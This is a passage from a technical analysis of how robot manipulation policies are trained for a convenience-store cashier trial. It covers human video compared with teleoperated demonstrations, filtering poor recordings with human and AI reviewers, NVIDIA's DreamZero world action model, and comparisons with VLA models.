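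The market for such video is already large. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026) reports that one American customer of the Korean video-analysis company TwelveLabs, which deals in robot training data, was asking for at least 7.3 million hours of video analysis a year by September.

Human hands differ from robot grippers, though. Kareer and colleagues tracked the hands of people wearing head-mounted cameras, but found it hard to estimate how far a hand was open while it held something. Their model therefore had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot recordings alone, which is a large part of the job for a robot that has to grip a bottle of tea.

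Four experiments from 2026 allow direct comparison of success rates or task scores. *Hand2Robot* covers placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast. *FOMI* covers tasks with a lot of contact, and its "human" recordings come from a device that captures a person's movements without a robot. *EgoHumanoid-V2* includes a test in which a humanoid closes a laptop. *HumanEgo* divides 30 minutes of recording between remote control and first-person video in different proportions.

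| Experiment | Remote-controlled only | Human only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand2Robot* | 48.3% with 20 recordings, 81.7% with 60 | 8.3% with 100 | 80.0% with 20 remote-controlled and 100 human |
| *FOMI* | 70.5% with 25 | 42.0% with 25, 78.4% with 100 | Not compared |
| *EgoHumanoid-V2*, laptop | 63.3% with 50 | 53.3% with 200 | Not compared |
| *HumanEgo* | 65% with 30 minutes | 95% with 30 minutes | 90% with 7.5 minutes remote-controlled and 22.5 human |

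In *Hand2Robot*, 100 human recordings replaced about 40 remote-controlled ones, but only because the policy was also trained on 20 recordings from the robot. *DexRoam* (2026) reports a similar result. Its policies never succeeded when trained on 50 human demonstrations per task and none from the robot. Adding 25 robot demonstrations made them perform at least as well as a policy trained on 50 robot demonstrations.

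The savings also shrink when measured in working time instead of recordings. In *FOMI*, operators made 8.4 remote-controlled demonstrations in ten minutes, against 17.8 without a robot. Half an hour is therefore enough for about 25 remote-controlled demonstrations, which led to 70.5% success, or about 50 robot-free ones, which led to 59.1%. The robot-free method may still be cheaper, but it isn't a better use of the operator's time until the set of demonstrations is larger.

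*EgoHumanoid-V2* shows the same effect. A human recording took 76% less work than a robot one, but the policy needed more of them. When the humanoid had to pull a curtain, training on 200 human recordings gave a score of 53.3%, close to the 56.7% from 50 robot recordings, but saved only 27% of the work.

*HumanEgo* contradicts the other experiments. Its policy did best with no robot recordings at all, and adding even a few minutes of them made it worse. The paper attributes this to the smoother, quicker movements in the human video, which has almost no idle time. Its method also describes a scene in a way meant to stay the same whether a hand or a gripper does the work, so the policy has less to adapt between human video and robot. The result is serious, but it comes from one method with half an hour of data, and a shop-robot maker would be rash to give up remote control because of it.

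Kareer and colleagues suggest that experiments with human video turn out so differently because the video helps only models that have already learned from a wide variety of robot recordings. They added 14 hours of it to the training of a Physical Intelligence model, to cover places, objects and rules that the robot recordings lacked. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%. The robot also learned to sort eggs by colour, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Models with little or no earlier training on varied robot recordings gained nothing from the human video.

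So human video can reduce the number of remote-controlled recordings a company needs to teach a robot something new, but in this case it worked because people had already made a great many such recordings. Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm. Both helped the robot learn to clear a table, but neither helped as much as recordings from the robot itself. This matters for the trial because DreamZero had already been trained on data from the AgiBot G1 when Telexistence began using it. That training can help, but it is unlikely to replace recordings from the TX-G2.

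Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *XRZero-G0*, make the strongest claim about cost. Their operators wear a headset and a backpack computer and hold grippers like a robot's. They report that training on ten parts of these recordings to one part from a real robot worked about as well as training on robot recordings alone, and that the data cost a twentieth as much to collect. The team works for X Square Robot, a robot company with an interest in the method, but it takes care over quality. Its software rejects movements that the robot's joints couldn't follow, and the team replays a sample on a real robot to check that the task succeeds.

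Even the most optimistic of these mixtures includes some robot recordings. *EgoEngine* (2026) converts human video into artificial robot demonstrations and concludes that these don't always replace good real ones. On one task, demonstrations recorded by remote control still gave better results than the artificial ones at the largest amount of data.

World action models may learn more from human video than VLAs do. A video of a hand lifting a bottle shows how the bottle moves, and a model that predicts images can learn from this even if a robot could never copy the hand. In *EgoWAM* (2026), world action models benefited more consistently from large amounts of first-person video than policies that only imitate movements did. NVIDIA has also tried human video with DreamZero. If the advantage holds for shop work, it would be a reason to choose DreamZero separate from its performance on Telexistence's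 existing recordings.

### Simulation and practice

Simulation can reduce human work further. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spends about a minute filming a task and scanning the scene. Software then rebuilds the objects, varies them and generates 2,000 robot episodes, all within two and a half hours. An operator would need two hours to record 150 demonstrations by remote control. Both methods also need half an hour to set up the robot.

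This works for placing solid objects, which are fairly easy to simulate. A plastic bag is harder because it folds and sticks to itself, and the trial team had no simulator for the till work. Someone would have to build one first, and the comparison should include the time that takes. *Zetta-RSR* also leaves out this time. Its simulation ran unattended for five hours, but nobody logged the work of preparing and debugging it.

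*Zetta-RSR* is more informative about robots that practise under supervision. One person watched four robots, which collected 600 recordings in six or seven hours, depending on the model that controlled them. Recording the same number by remote control had taken two people a combined 64 hours. The robots first had to learn from 300 human demonstrations, which took another 32 hours, but the total is still about 39 hours at most. Telexistence could do something similar if its robots' mistakes are easy to clean up, because it already has the shops and its operators in Manila already watch many robots at once.

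### The Motion Data Factory

In August 2025, Telexistence announced that it would also sell demonstrations. Its "Motion Data Factory" would record robot movements to order from January 2026 for robot makers, startups, universities and research institutes in Japan, the United States and Europe. According to Telexistence's *Launching a Robotic Motion Dataset Generation Service in January 2026*, the price depends on the number of hours multiplied by the complexity of the task, but the announcement doesn't list any prices. The company compares the service to electricity or telecommunications.

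The formula suggests that human time still dominates the cost. Each new hour of demonstrations takes an hour at the controls and a good deal of related work. The figures in *Zetta-RSR* imply about 2.7 hours of work for each recorded hour, and those in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* imply about 4.3. If reviewers then reject half of the recordings, as they did with the trial's block-picking set, each usable hour takes between 5.3 and 8.6 hours of work, and the robot is an additional cost.

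Difficult tasks presumably cost more because operators fail more often and take longer to reset the scene. Under hourly pricing, the buyer also pays more for the same work if an operator is slow or the robot stands idle. Telexistence cleans and selects the data only as an optional extra, so a customer who declines it may pay for a lot of footage that is useless for training. Charging per successful demonstration would avoid this, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as success.

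Karl Pertsch, one of Kareer's co-authors, told Davison in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that he expects the cost of robot data to fall rapidly once robots earn money while they collect it. Telexistence's drink-stocking robots already do this, and the company wants to use its data-collection system for the Astra humanoid too. But the stocking robots move bottles in a chilled back room, so their data doesn't show how to scan a barcode or open a bag. Until a humanoid is good enough to earn money at the till, Telexistence will have to pay people to record that work.

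## How bad recordings are filtered out

People reviewed 183 recordings of the real robot picking up coloured blocks for the trial and rejected 91 of them, or 49.7%. AWS names three typical faults: the robot sits idle, the operator picks up a block of the wrong colour, or a human hand appears in the picture. Other robot makers also discard a lot of their recordings. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a team that kept 50,000 of roughly 90,000 hours.

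### How each fault misleads a policy

Pauses in a recording can teach a policy to stand still. Suppose an operator holds the gripper above a block for three seconds to judge the distance. At 30 images a second, the recording contains about 90 nearly identical images, most of them followed by no movement. A policy that receives only the latest image can't tell how long it has waited, so it may copy the pause, receive the same image again, and never lower the gripper. *MoMaGen* (2025) describes operators who hesitated like this because they found depth hard to judge in a simulator, and it removes every stretch of five time steps in which the joints hardly moved.

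In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) measured how often policies idle, or get stuck. They trained policies on human demonstrations of nine two-armed tasks in a simulator, and 84.9% of the failed attempts contained idling. The arms tended to stall just before a difficult grasp, repeating the same tiny, useless movement.

If the instruction is "pick up the blue block" and the operator takes the purple one, the movement may be perfect, but the policy learns to give less weight to the word "blue". In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) gave 30% of a set of simulated demonstrations the wrong instruction. They then tested the trained policy in familiar scenes but asked for a different object than usual. It grasped the requested object in 28.3% of attempts and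 the usual one in 40.3%. After they filtered out the suspicious demonstrations, the figures were 41.4% and 14.3%.

An ordinary test may not reveal this fault. When the scene made it clear which object to pick up, the policy trained on the faulty instructions succeeded 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the policy trained on filtered data, at 83.2%. But in a shop with ten kinds of tea, a robot needs to follow the instruction to pick the right one.

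If a hand often appears just before the robot moves, the policy may treat it as a cue that will be missing in the shop. DreamZero also has to predict camera images, so it may learn to predict hands. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, measured the effect of a similar coincidence in a task where a robot had to pull a book off a shelf. In the demonstrations, operators had mostly pulled horizontally when the background was white. The robot often did the same in front of a white background, even when another book was lying on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the team removed demonstrations that had contributed to the failures.

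### How the AI reviewer works

Watching every recording takes a lot of time, so the trial team automated the review with AI models that can interpret video. Software cuts each recording into 30-second segments. The Movement Agent checks whether the robot is active, and the Environment Agent checks for anything that doesn't belong in the scene, such as a hand. The system flags a recording as low-quality if it contains more than 60 seconds of inactivity or anything unusual in the surroundings.

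In the second phase, the reviewer passes or fails the whole demonstration based on the inactivity and whether the robot completed the task. A wrong-coloured block presumably counts as an incomplete task, since neither agent in the first phase checks the colour.

The 60-second limit is generous. AWS doesn't say whether the idle time must be continuous, but a recording with 50 idle seconds can pass either way. The data pipeline in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) removes every pause longer than half a second and drops a whole recording only if bad moments dominate it. The training notes for openpi, Physical Intelligence's open-source software, recommend removing idle moments from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, and report that this significantly improved policies.

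NVIDIA also removed idle movements from DreamZero's original training data, according to its paper on the model, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). AWS doesn't mention trimming pauses from the recordings that passed its review. If the team left the pauses in, fine-tuning may have taught DreamZero to pause, which NVIDIA had tried to avoid.

Some faults don't show up in the video. The reviewers in *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reject a recording if the robot reacts 300 milliseconds or more after the operator's command. In *From Foundation to Application*, software draws the robot over the video at its recorded joint positions, and people check that the drawing lines up with the robot in the video. An AI reviewer that only watches video would miss a recording whose joint positions lag behind its images.

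### Do the AI and the people agree?

The AI reviewer rejected 72 of the 183 block-picking recordings, or 39.3%. AWS calls this "roughly consistent" with the 91 that people rejected and concludes that the reviewer works as a first filter. Owens repeats this conclusion. But similar totals don't show that the AI and the people rejected the same recordings. A program that picked 72 recordings at random would match the human total just as well, and on average only about 36 of its choices would be among the 91.

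| Recordings that both rejected | Share of the 91 that the AI caught | Share of the AI's 72 that people also rejected | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (the most possible) | 79% | 100% | 164 of 183 |
| 36 (about what chance would give) | 40% | 50% | 92 of 183 |
| 0 (the fewest possible) | 0% | 0% | 20 of 183 |

Even in the best case, the AI passed 19 recordings that people rejected, or 17% of the 111 it passed. In the worst case, the AI and people rejected entirely different recordings. This is arithmetically possible because the 72 recordings the AI rejected and the 91 people rejected add up to 163, which is less than the total of 183.

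The true overlap is probably well above chance. AWS attributes the difference mainly to the AI's trouble telling blue from purple and to oddities that only a careful person noticed, so someone evidently looked at individual recordings. But confusing the colours may lead the AI either to pass a recording in which the operator picked up the wrong block or to reject a good one because it mistakes a blue block for purple. Wrongly rejecting good recordings raises the AI's total number of rejections and brings it closer to the human total.

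The team could settle this by publishing the number of recordings that both rejected. If that number is $x$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x}{72}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{x}{91}$$

Precision is the share of the AI's rejections that were right, and recall is the share of bad recordings that it caught, taking the human verdicts as correct. Low precision wastes good recordings that operators spent time making, while low recall leaves bad ones in the training data. Holk and colleagues report both for 2,980 recordings of a real robot handling bottles and mugs, many of which they had deliberately paired with wrong instructions. Their method had a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 84.9%. A stripped-down version caught every bad recording, but two-thirds of those it flagged were good.

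Human verdicts can be wrong too. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) used only successful demonstrations. Some still taught the robot unreliable techniques, such as gripping a marker pen by the edge of its cap, and the team notes that people may find these hard to recognise. Two people could review the 183 recordings separately, and how often they agree would show how much agreement to expect from the AI.

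### What filtering does to success rates

To find the unreliable techniques, Chen, Lessing and colleagues trained a policy on all the demonstrations, had the robot attempt the task with it, and trained a second program to tell successful attempts from failed ones. They then removed the demonstrations that looked more like the failures and trained the policy again. On four real-world tasks, including picking up a strawberry and putting a spoon in a holder, the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 attempts per policy on each task.

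Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, used a small set of trusted recordings instead. For each moment in a new recording, their software works out how training on it would change the policy's parameters. It compares this change, $g$, with the average change, $\bar g$, from trusted moments that look similar and have a similar instruction:

$$s = \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \bar g \rVert}$$

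A score near 1 means both push the policy in the same direction, and a negative score means they conflict. The software averages the scores over each recording and removes the recordings with the lowest averages.

The team tested this on four real-robot tasks, such as hanging up a cup and tidying away a pen. Each task had 100 demonstrations, 20 of them by less skilled operators. The policy trained on all the recordings succeeded in 35% of 80 attempts. Removing the worst 10% of recordings raised this to 50%, removing 20% raised it to 63.75%, and removing 30% gave 61.25%. When the software set the cut-off automatically, the success rate was 67.5%.

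In a simulator, Xu and colleagues put the images and movements out of step in 10% of the recordings. Removing the 10% with the lowest scores increased the success rate from 84.0% to 91.6%, whereas removing a random 10% resulted in 83.4%, so a smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the gain.

Checking recordings as soon as operators finish them could save more work than filtering them later. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) presents a system that assesses each episode immediately and gives the operator plain-language feedback on what to improve. The trial's AI reviewer might also be useful for this, because an operator who learns about a wrong-coloured block straight away can record the episode again.

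### When filtering does harm

Throwing out a recording also throws out whatever was good in it. On a real robot, Holk and colleagues compared removing demonstrations with the wrong instruction to correcting the instruction. They started with 1,260 demonstrations of simple actions with a mug and a piece of paper, and again made 30% of the instructions wrong. Each overall figure comes from 80 attempts, 20 of them at placing an object:

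| Training data | Overall success | Success at placing |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings, faulty instructions included | 73.8% | 50% |
| Suspicious recordings removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Suspicious recordings given a new instruction | 90.0% | 65% |

The gain from removal is small and could be chance, and 20 attempts are too few to be sure that placing got worse. Correction did better on both measures, which makes sense because the movements were fine. Similarly, if an operator picked up a purple block by mistake, Telexistence could keep the recording and change "blue" to "purple" in the instruction. The current AI reviewer would be a poor choice for making that correction.

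Cutting out pauses can also make a policy worse. Chen, Brakel and colleagues removed very small movements from their training data and let the policy carry out longer sequences of actions between observations. The share of failures with idling fell from 84.9% to 3.5%, but overall success often fell too, probably because operators make small movements when a task needs precision and the filter removed these examples of the hardest part. Nudging a stalled arm back towards its starting position worked better, raising average success in the simulator by 4.4 points without any new training.

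Agia and colleagues found that the right amount of filtering depends on the task. For a simple lifting task in a simulator, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best results. For a task with a square peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Xu and colleagues got better results on the same peg task after removing half the recordings, but they fine-tuned a model already trained on data from other robots, while Agia and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. A model with earlier training may need fewer examples, which would favour strict filtering for DreamZero, although the TX-G2 is a new robot for it.

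Filtering for consistent movements can remove useful demonstrations. In another of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up first. When the team secretly changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, sliding failed every time. Filters that selected for consistent movements rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low-quality, and the robot kept sliding the bin. A filter based on the robot's failures kept more of the pick-up demonstrations and raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

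Keeping only smooth successes has a similar drawback. According to *DreamVLA* (2026), it leaves fewer examples of difficult scenes and little corrective behaviour. A recording of an operator dropping a block and picking it up again may be more useful than one of an operator succeeding the first time. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) calls filtering wasteful and proposes using poor recordings for only part of the process in which a policy learns to turn random numbers into movements.

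Imperfect data may be especially useful for training a model that predicts video. In *PlayWorld* (2026), robots played with objects without supervision, and models trained on this play predicted contact between objects better than models trained on human-collected data. They were up to 40% better at tasks such as predicting failures. But those models only predict the results of movements they are given. DreamZero also chooses the movements, and NVIDIA found that it closely follows its own predicted video, so if it learns from clumsy recordings to predict a dropped bottle, it may well drop one.

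A filter that removes unusual recordings along with bad ones could make NVIDIA's DreamZero worse, because DreamZero seems to learn better from varied recordings. NVIDIA trained one version on 500 hours of varied recordings and another on 500 hours of repetitive ones. On easy pick-and-place tasks, the version trained on varied recordings completed 50% of the work on average, and the other completed 33%.

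### The comparison missing from the trial

AWS writes that noisy data "measurably degrades what the model learns", but it doesn't publish a measurement of this from the trial, such as the success rate or offline error for DreamZero trained on the same recordings with and without filtering. It also blames noise for part of the zero score in the simulator and for sudden jumps in error during training on real recordings. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't report testing either.

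Testing DreamZero in the simulator before and after filtering might have shown no successes either time, because the real robot's data didn't match the simulated robot. The team could instead train one copy of DreamZero on all 183 recordings, one on the 92 that people approved, and one on 92 chosen at random, then test each on the physical robot. The random set would help distinguish the effect of better data from the effect of less data. A fourth copy, trained on the 111 recordings that the AI approved, would show how much lower the success rate would be if Telexistence left the review to the AI.

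## How DreamZero predicts a scene and chooses movements

Suppose a robot is told to "put the tea in the bag", but the plastic bag on the shop counter has sagged shut. A vision-language-action model (VLA) directly produces arm movements, which may well open the bag if operators opened sagging bags in the demonstrations. DreamZero produces both movements and a short video in which the gripper takes hold of the plastic and the mouth of the bag opens.

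The two kinds of policy also start from different models. Developers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model trained on still images and text. That training helps a robot find the green tea among six other drinks, but NVIDIA argues that it doesn't teach the model how a towel folds or where an object lands when a gripper releases it. DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a starting image and a written description. Web videos show many objects folding and falling, so NVIDIA expected robot training to be easier, with its main purpose being to teach the model how a particular robot's movements correspond to what its cameras record.

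### From video to movements

NVIDIA's paper on DreamZero, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, writes the joint prediction as a product of two simpler ones:

$$\pi(o_{l:l+H},\, a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l},\, c,\, q_l) = \pi(o_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l},\, c,\, q_l)\;\pi(a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l+H},\, q_l)$$

Here $\pi$ is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The present moment is $l$, and $H$ is how far ahead the model predicts. The camera images up to now are $o_{0:l}$, the coming images are $o_{l:l+H}$, and the coming movements are $a_{l:l+H}$. The written instruction is $c$, and the present position of the joints is $q_l$.

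The factor $\pi(o_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l}, c, q_l)$ is a video prediction. It gives the probability of each way the scene might continue, given the instruction. The factor $\pi(a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l+H}, q_l)$ covers what roboticists call inverse dynamics, which here means working out the movements that would produce the whole video, including the predicted part.

The instruction $c$ appears only in the video prediction. Once the predicted video shows the left gripper closing on the tea, the word "tea" adds nothing to the calculation of joint movements. How well DreamZero follows instructions therefore depends mostly on whether it predicts the right video.

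Video doesn't always show whether a gripper is holding a bottle firmly or is about to let it slip. Nearly all world action models use only camera images, although delicate contact also requires data on touch and force, according to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences before they move*.

NVIDIA trained a single network to produce both the video and the movements, rather than a separate model for each, because it expected the movements to match the video more closely that way. DreamZero therefore refines the two together instead of completing the video first.

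### Training on noise

NVIDIA trained DreamZero with flow matching, a method for turning random numbers into realistic data. The software cuts each recording into chunks, which last 1.6 seconds in NVIDIA's data, and compresses the video in each chunk into a smaller set of numbers. It then mixes the video and the movements with random noise:

$$z_{t}^k = t_k z_1^k + (1-t_k)\, z_0^k, \qquad a_{t}^k = t_k a_1^k + (1-t_k)\, a_0^k$$

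For chunk number $k$, $z_1^k$ is the compressed video and $a_1^k$ is the recorded movements, while $z_0^k$ and $a_0^k$ are pure noise. A random number $t_k$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions of the mixture, from all noise at 0 to all recording at 1. The video and the movements share the same $t_k$.

The network receives the mixture and has to predict the difference between the recording and the noise, which the paper calls the velocity:

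$$v^k = [z_1^k, a_1^k] - [z_0^k, a_0^k]$$

For example, suppose one movement value in the recording is 0.8 and the noise value is −0.4. If $t_k$ is 0.25, the mixture is −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2. Predicting that velocity is enough to recover the recorded value, because three-quarters of the way remains and −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

Training adjusts the network to make this number as small as possible:

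$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} w(t_k)\left\lVert u_\theta\big([z_{t}^k, a_{t}^k];\, \mathcal{C}_k, c, q_k, t_k\big) - v^k \right\rVert^2\right]$$

The network $u_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, predicts the velocity. Its inputs are the mixture, the earlier chunks of the recording without noise ($\mathcal{C}_k$), the instruction ($c$), the joint positions for this chunk ($q_k$) and the proportions of the mixture ($t_k$). The double bars and the square give the squared difference between the predicted and the correct velocity. The weight $w(t_k)$ can make some noise levels count more than others. $M$ is the number of chunks, normally four, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many recordings and random mixtures.

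### One cycle at the counter

When DreamZero controls a robot, the software joins the images from all the cameras into a single picture and compresses it. It also converts the instruction and the joint positions into a form the network can use. It then fills the next 1.6 seconds of video and movements with random noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts a velocity, and the software shifts the video and movements slightly in that direction. On the AgiBot G1, the noise becomes eight images and 48 movements that match them.

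A filter smooths out jitter in the movements, and the arm begins to carry them out while the computer works on the next prediction. The cameras record what happens, and the software replaces the predicted images with the real ones as the starting point for later predictions. If the predicted video showed the bottle in the gripper but the bottle slipped, the next prediction starts with the bottle on the counter.

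A model that continued from its own predicted video would carry the mistakes in each prediction into the next. NVIDIA writes that replacing that video with real images eliminates this build-up of errors, which is true for the video. The robot can still drift in the way Ross and Bagnell described, because real images of an unfamiliar situation differ from those in the training data.

### NVIDIA's tests

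Operators recorded about 500 hours with the AgiBot G1 in 22 places, including supermarkets, restaurants, homes and offices. The average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 sub-tasks. NVIDIA cared more about variety than repetition, so after operators had recorded a task in 50 episodes, the team took it off the list and the operators had to think of new ones.

NVIDIA compared DreamZero with two VLAs, its own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It trained two versions of each VLA on the same 500 hours of data. One version started from a vision-language model without any robot training, and the other started from a model already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from various robots. NVIDIA tested the models in new surroundings with new objects.

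Tasks in the training data, such as folding a shirt, counted as "seen", and tasks outside it, such as ironing or untying shoelaces, counted as "unseen". Folding a shirt of a different colour and size was still a seen task, but folding socks would have counted as unseen. Each model made 80 attempts at the ten seen tasks and 80 at the ten unseen ones.

| Average task progress on the AgiBot G1 | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training |
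|---|---|---|
| Ten seen tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Ten unseen tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |

The vision-language-action models (VLAs) without earlier robot training made almost no progress. DreamZero had no earlier robot training either, but it did better than VLAs that had learned from far more robot data. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

Size might explain some of the gap, since DreamZero has more than four times as many parameters as π0.5. NVIDIA tested this by building larger VLAs from vision-language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, keeping half the layers of each. These VLAs made 0% task progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, and the arm often hovered near an object without touching it. But they lacked the earlier robot training that had made such a difference to the smaller VLAs, and might do much better with it.

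The advantage of varied recordings over repetitive ones was measured on the same easy tasks. The repetitive set contained 70 tasks, each with many demonstrations in which the objects were in similar positions. Telexistence's 692 cashier recordings seem closer to the repetitive set. This repetition may matter less in a shop, where the robot does the same work at the same counter every day, than in NVIDIA's tests in unfamiliar places.

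### Progress without completion

Task progress gives partial credit, so a robot that packs seven of ten pieces of fruit scores 70%, even though a person has to finish the job. An average of 62.2% could mean that the robot finished 62.2% of its attempts and made no progress in the rest, or that it got 62.2% of the way every time and never finished. A shop would much prefer the first, because staff could give the robot the jobs it can finish.

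NVIDIA reports both measures for a second set of tests, on a single-armed robot called the Franka. The company trained DreamZero separately for this robot on DROID, the public collection of recordings. The figures below are for 20 tasks whose verbs don't appear in DROID, each attempted twice.

| Policy | Average task progress | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% (9 of 40) |
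| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |

DreamZero got about halfway through the task on average but completed fewer than a quarter of its attempts. The two VLAs rank differently by average progress than by completed attempts, although a difference of two completed attempts could easily be chance.

### After training for one job

A shop needs a robot that is good at a few known jobs, so the most relevant experiment is the one in which NVIDIA trained the models further on three tasks: folding a shirt (33 hours of demonstrations), clearing a table (40 hours) and packing ten pieces of fruit into a bag (12 hours). Each model then attempted each task ten times in a new place.

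DreamZero clearly beat the VLAs at packing fruit and performed comparably on the other two tasks. NVIDIA puts DreamZero's average lead at 10%, far below its lead of more than two to one in the general tests. The VLAs with earlier robot training seem to catch up once they have enough demonstrations of the job.

Fruit packing is the closest of the three tasks to bagging shopping, which is encouraging for Telexistence. It also had the fewest hours of demonstrations. Perhaps DreamZero's advantage is greatest when data is scarce, but three tasks that differ in many other ways can't establish that. If so, DreamZero would be most useful for new shop jobs and less useful for those Telexistence has already recorded at length.

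### Human video and a new robot

To test how much DreamZero can learn from video alone, NVIDIA trained it further on 12 minutes of first-person footage mixed with the original robot data. The footage showed people doing nine of the unseen tasks, eight times each. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different two-armed robot, the YAM, average progress rose to 55.4%.

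These gains are large for so little video, but they are uncertain. The standard errors are 7.6 points for the original model and 10.4 for the one trained on human video. If the two results are independent, the gain of 16 points is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The models trained on the extra video also had 10,000 more training steps than the original. NVIDIA doesn't report results for a model that had the extra steps without the extra video, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

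NVIDIA also adapted the AgiBot version of DreamZero to control the YAM, using 55 recordings totaling about 30 minutes. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up objects that weren't in those recordings, such as teddy bears, cup noodles and paper bags. This was the most relevant result for a company about to move the same model to its own robot, but NVIDIA doesn't give a success rate for it. The YAM also resembles the AgiBot G1, since both have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers. NVIDIA expects robots with more joints to need more data, because the same video could fit many more combinations of joint movements.

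### Where DreamZero fails

Most of DreamZero's failures begin in the predicted video. In one test, the instruction was to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The video showed the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did that instead. In another, the robot should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it taking the bread first, and the robot got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper.

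This makes failures easier to diagnose than with a VLA. Engineers can watch the predicted video and see whether the prediction was wrong or the arm failed to follow it. They could also have software check the video and stop the robot before it moves. The Decoder points out that without such a check, a confident but wrong prediction can set off a long chain of movements that is hard to stop.

A larger video model reduces such errors. With 14 billion parameters, DreamZero made 50% progress on the easy pick-and-place tasks. A version with 5 billion parameters made 21% progress and more often predicted things that couldn't happen. But the larger model needs much more computing power to run.

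DreamZero's memory covers only 6.6 seconds. A cashier robot might have to remember which of two identical bottles it has already scanned, and after seven seconds DreamZero could tell only if the bottles' positions made it clear. NVIDIA didn't test tasks that depend on memory, but it suggests handling them with either a longer memory or a separate program that plans the job and gives DreamZero one step at a time.

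NVIDIA also warns that DreamZero has trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock. Separating the two thin edges of a closed bag may need that much precision, although dropping a bottle into an open bag does not.

### Do world action models beat VLAs?

Tests by other groups don't give either approach a consistent lead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared several models in two simulators and changed the scenes in seven ways. They left DreamZero out. It would have needed retraining for the simulated robots, which was too expensive, and its warm-up of more than 15 minutes made thousands of test attempts impractical. Another world action model, LingBot-VA, did well in the simulator with a two-armed robot:

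| Change to the scene | LingBot-VA | π0.5 (VLA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 78.4% |
| Extra objects | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Different lighting | 89.0% | 49.6% |
| Different camera position | 28.9% | 45.6% |
| Different starting position of the robot | 36.2% | 27.6% |
| All seven kinds of change | 74.2% | 58.6% |

These results favour world action models for Telexistence because crowded counters and changes in light are common in shops, though a camera knocked out of place would be a serious problem. LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 13.7 points before anyone changed the scene and by 15.6 points overall afterwards, so most of its lead has little to do with coping better with change. The lead may partly reflect training, since Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 themselves but used a finished version of LingBot-VA.

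In the other simulator, which has a one-armed robot, π0.5 came first with 85.7%, ahead of the world action model Cosmos-Policy with 82.2%. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at 69.5% on the same test. So the ranking of the same two models can reverse when the robot and the tasks change.

Success rates may also miss differences in how the policies fail. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that, in simulations, world action models often brought the right object closer to its goal and disturbed the other objects less. This would be useful on a counter full of bottles, but the paper says its evidence doesn't show that predicting the future causes the improvement.

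#### The same data for both

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *EgoStudy*. They trained a VLA and a world action model on the same robot recordings and human video, for the same number of steps. After further training for a set of simulated kitchen tasks, each model made 240 attempts at them. With 1% of the human video, the VLA succeeded in 38.3% of attempts and the world action model in 39.6%. With all of the video, the VLA succeeded in 43.8% and the world action model in 45.4%.

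That final difference is four attempts out of 240. The world action model also started from the same 14-billion-parameter video model as DreamZero, while the VLA started from a vision-language model with only 4 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues conclude that world action models do better when human video is scarce and that VLAs gain more as it increases. They base this mainly on how closely the models' movements matched recorded ones, but the two gained about equally in completed tasks. More human video improved wrist position much more reliably than finger movements in both kinds of model.

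#### Is the video necessary?

A world action model differs from an ordinary VLA in its starting model, in what it learns about the future during training, and often in generating video while it controls the robot. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these differences separately in simulators. The researchers began with FastWAM, which learns to generate future video during training but doesn't generate it while controlling a robot.

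Without training to predict the future, FastWAM succeeded in 45.6% of tasks in scenes that differed from its training. Training it to generate future video raised this to 55.3%. The team then replaced video generation with a simpler exercise, predicting a compressed description of a later image from the current one, and success rose to 64.5%. After training, the team removed the part of the model that made these predictions.

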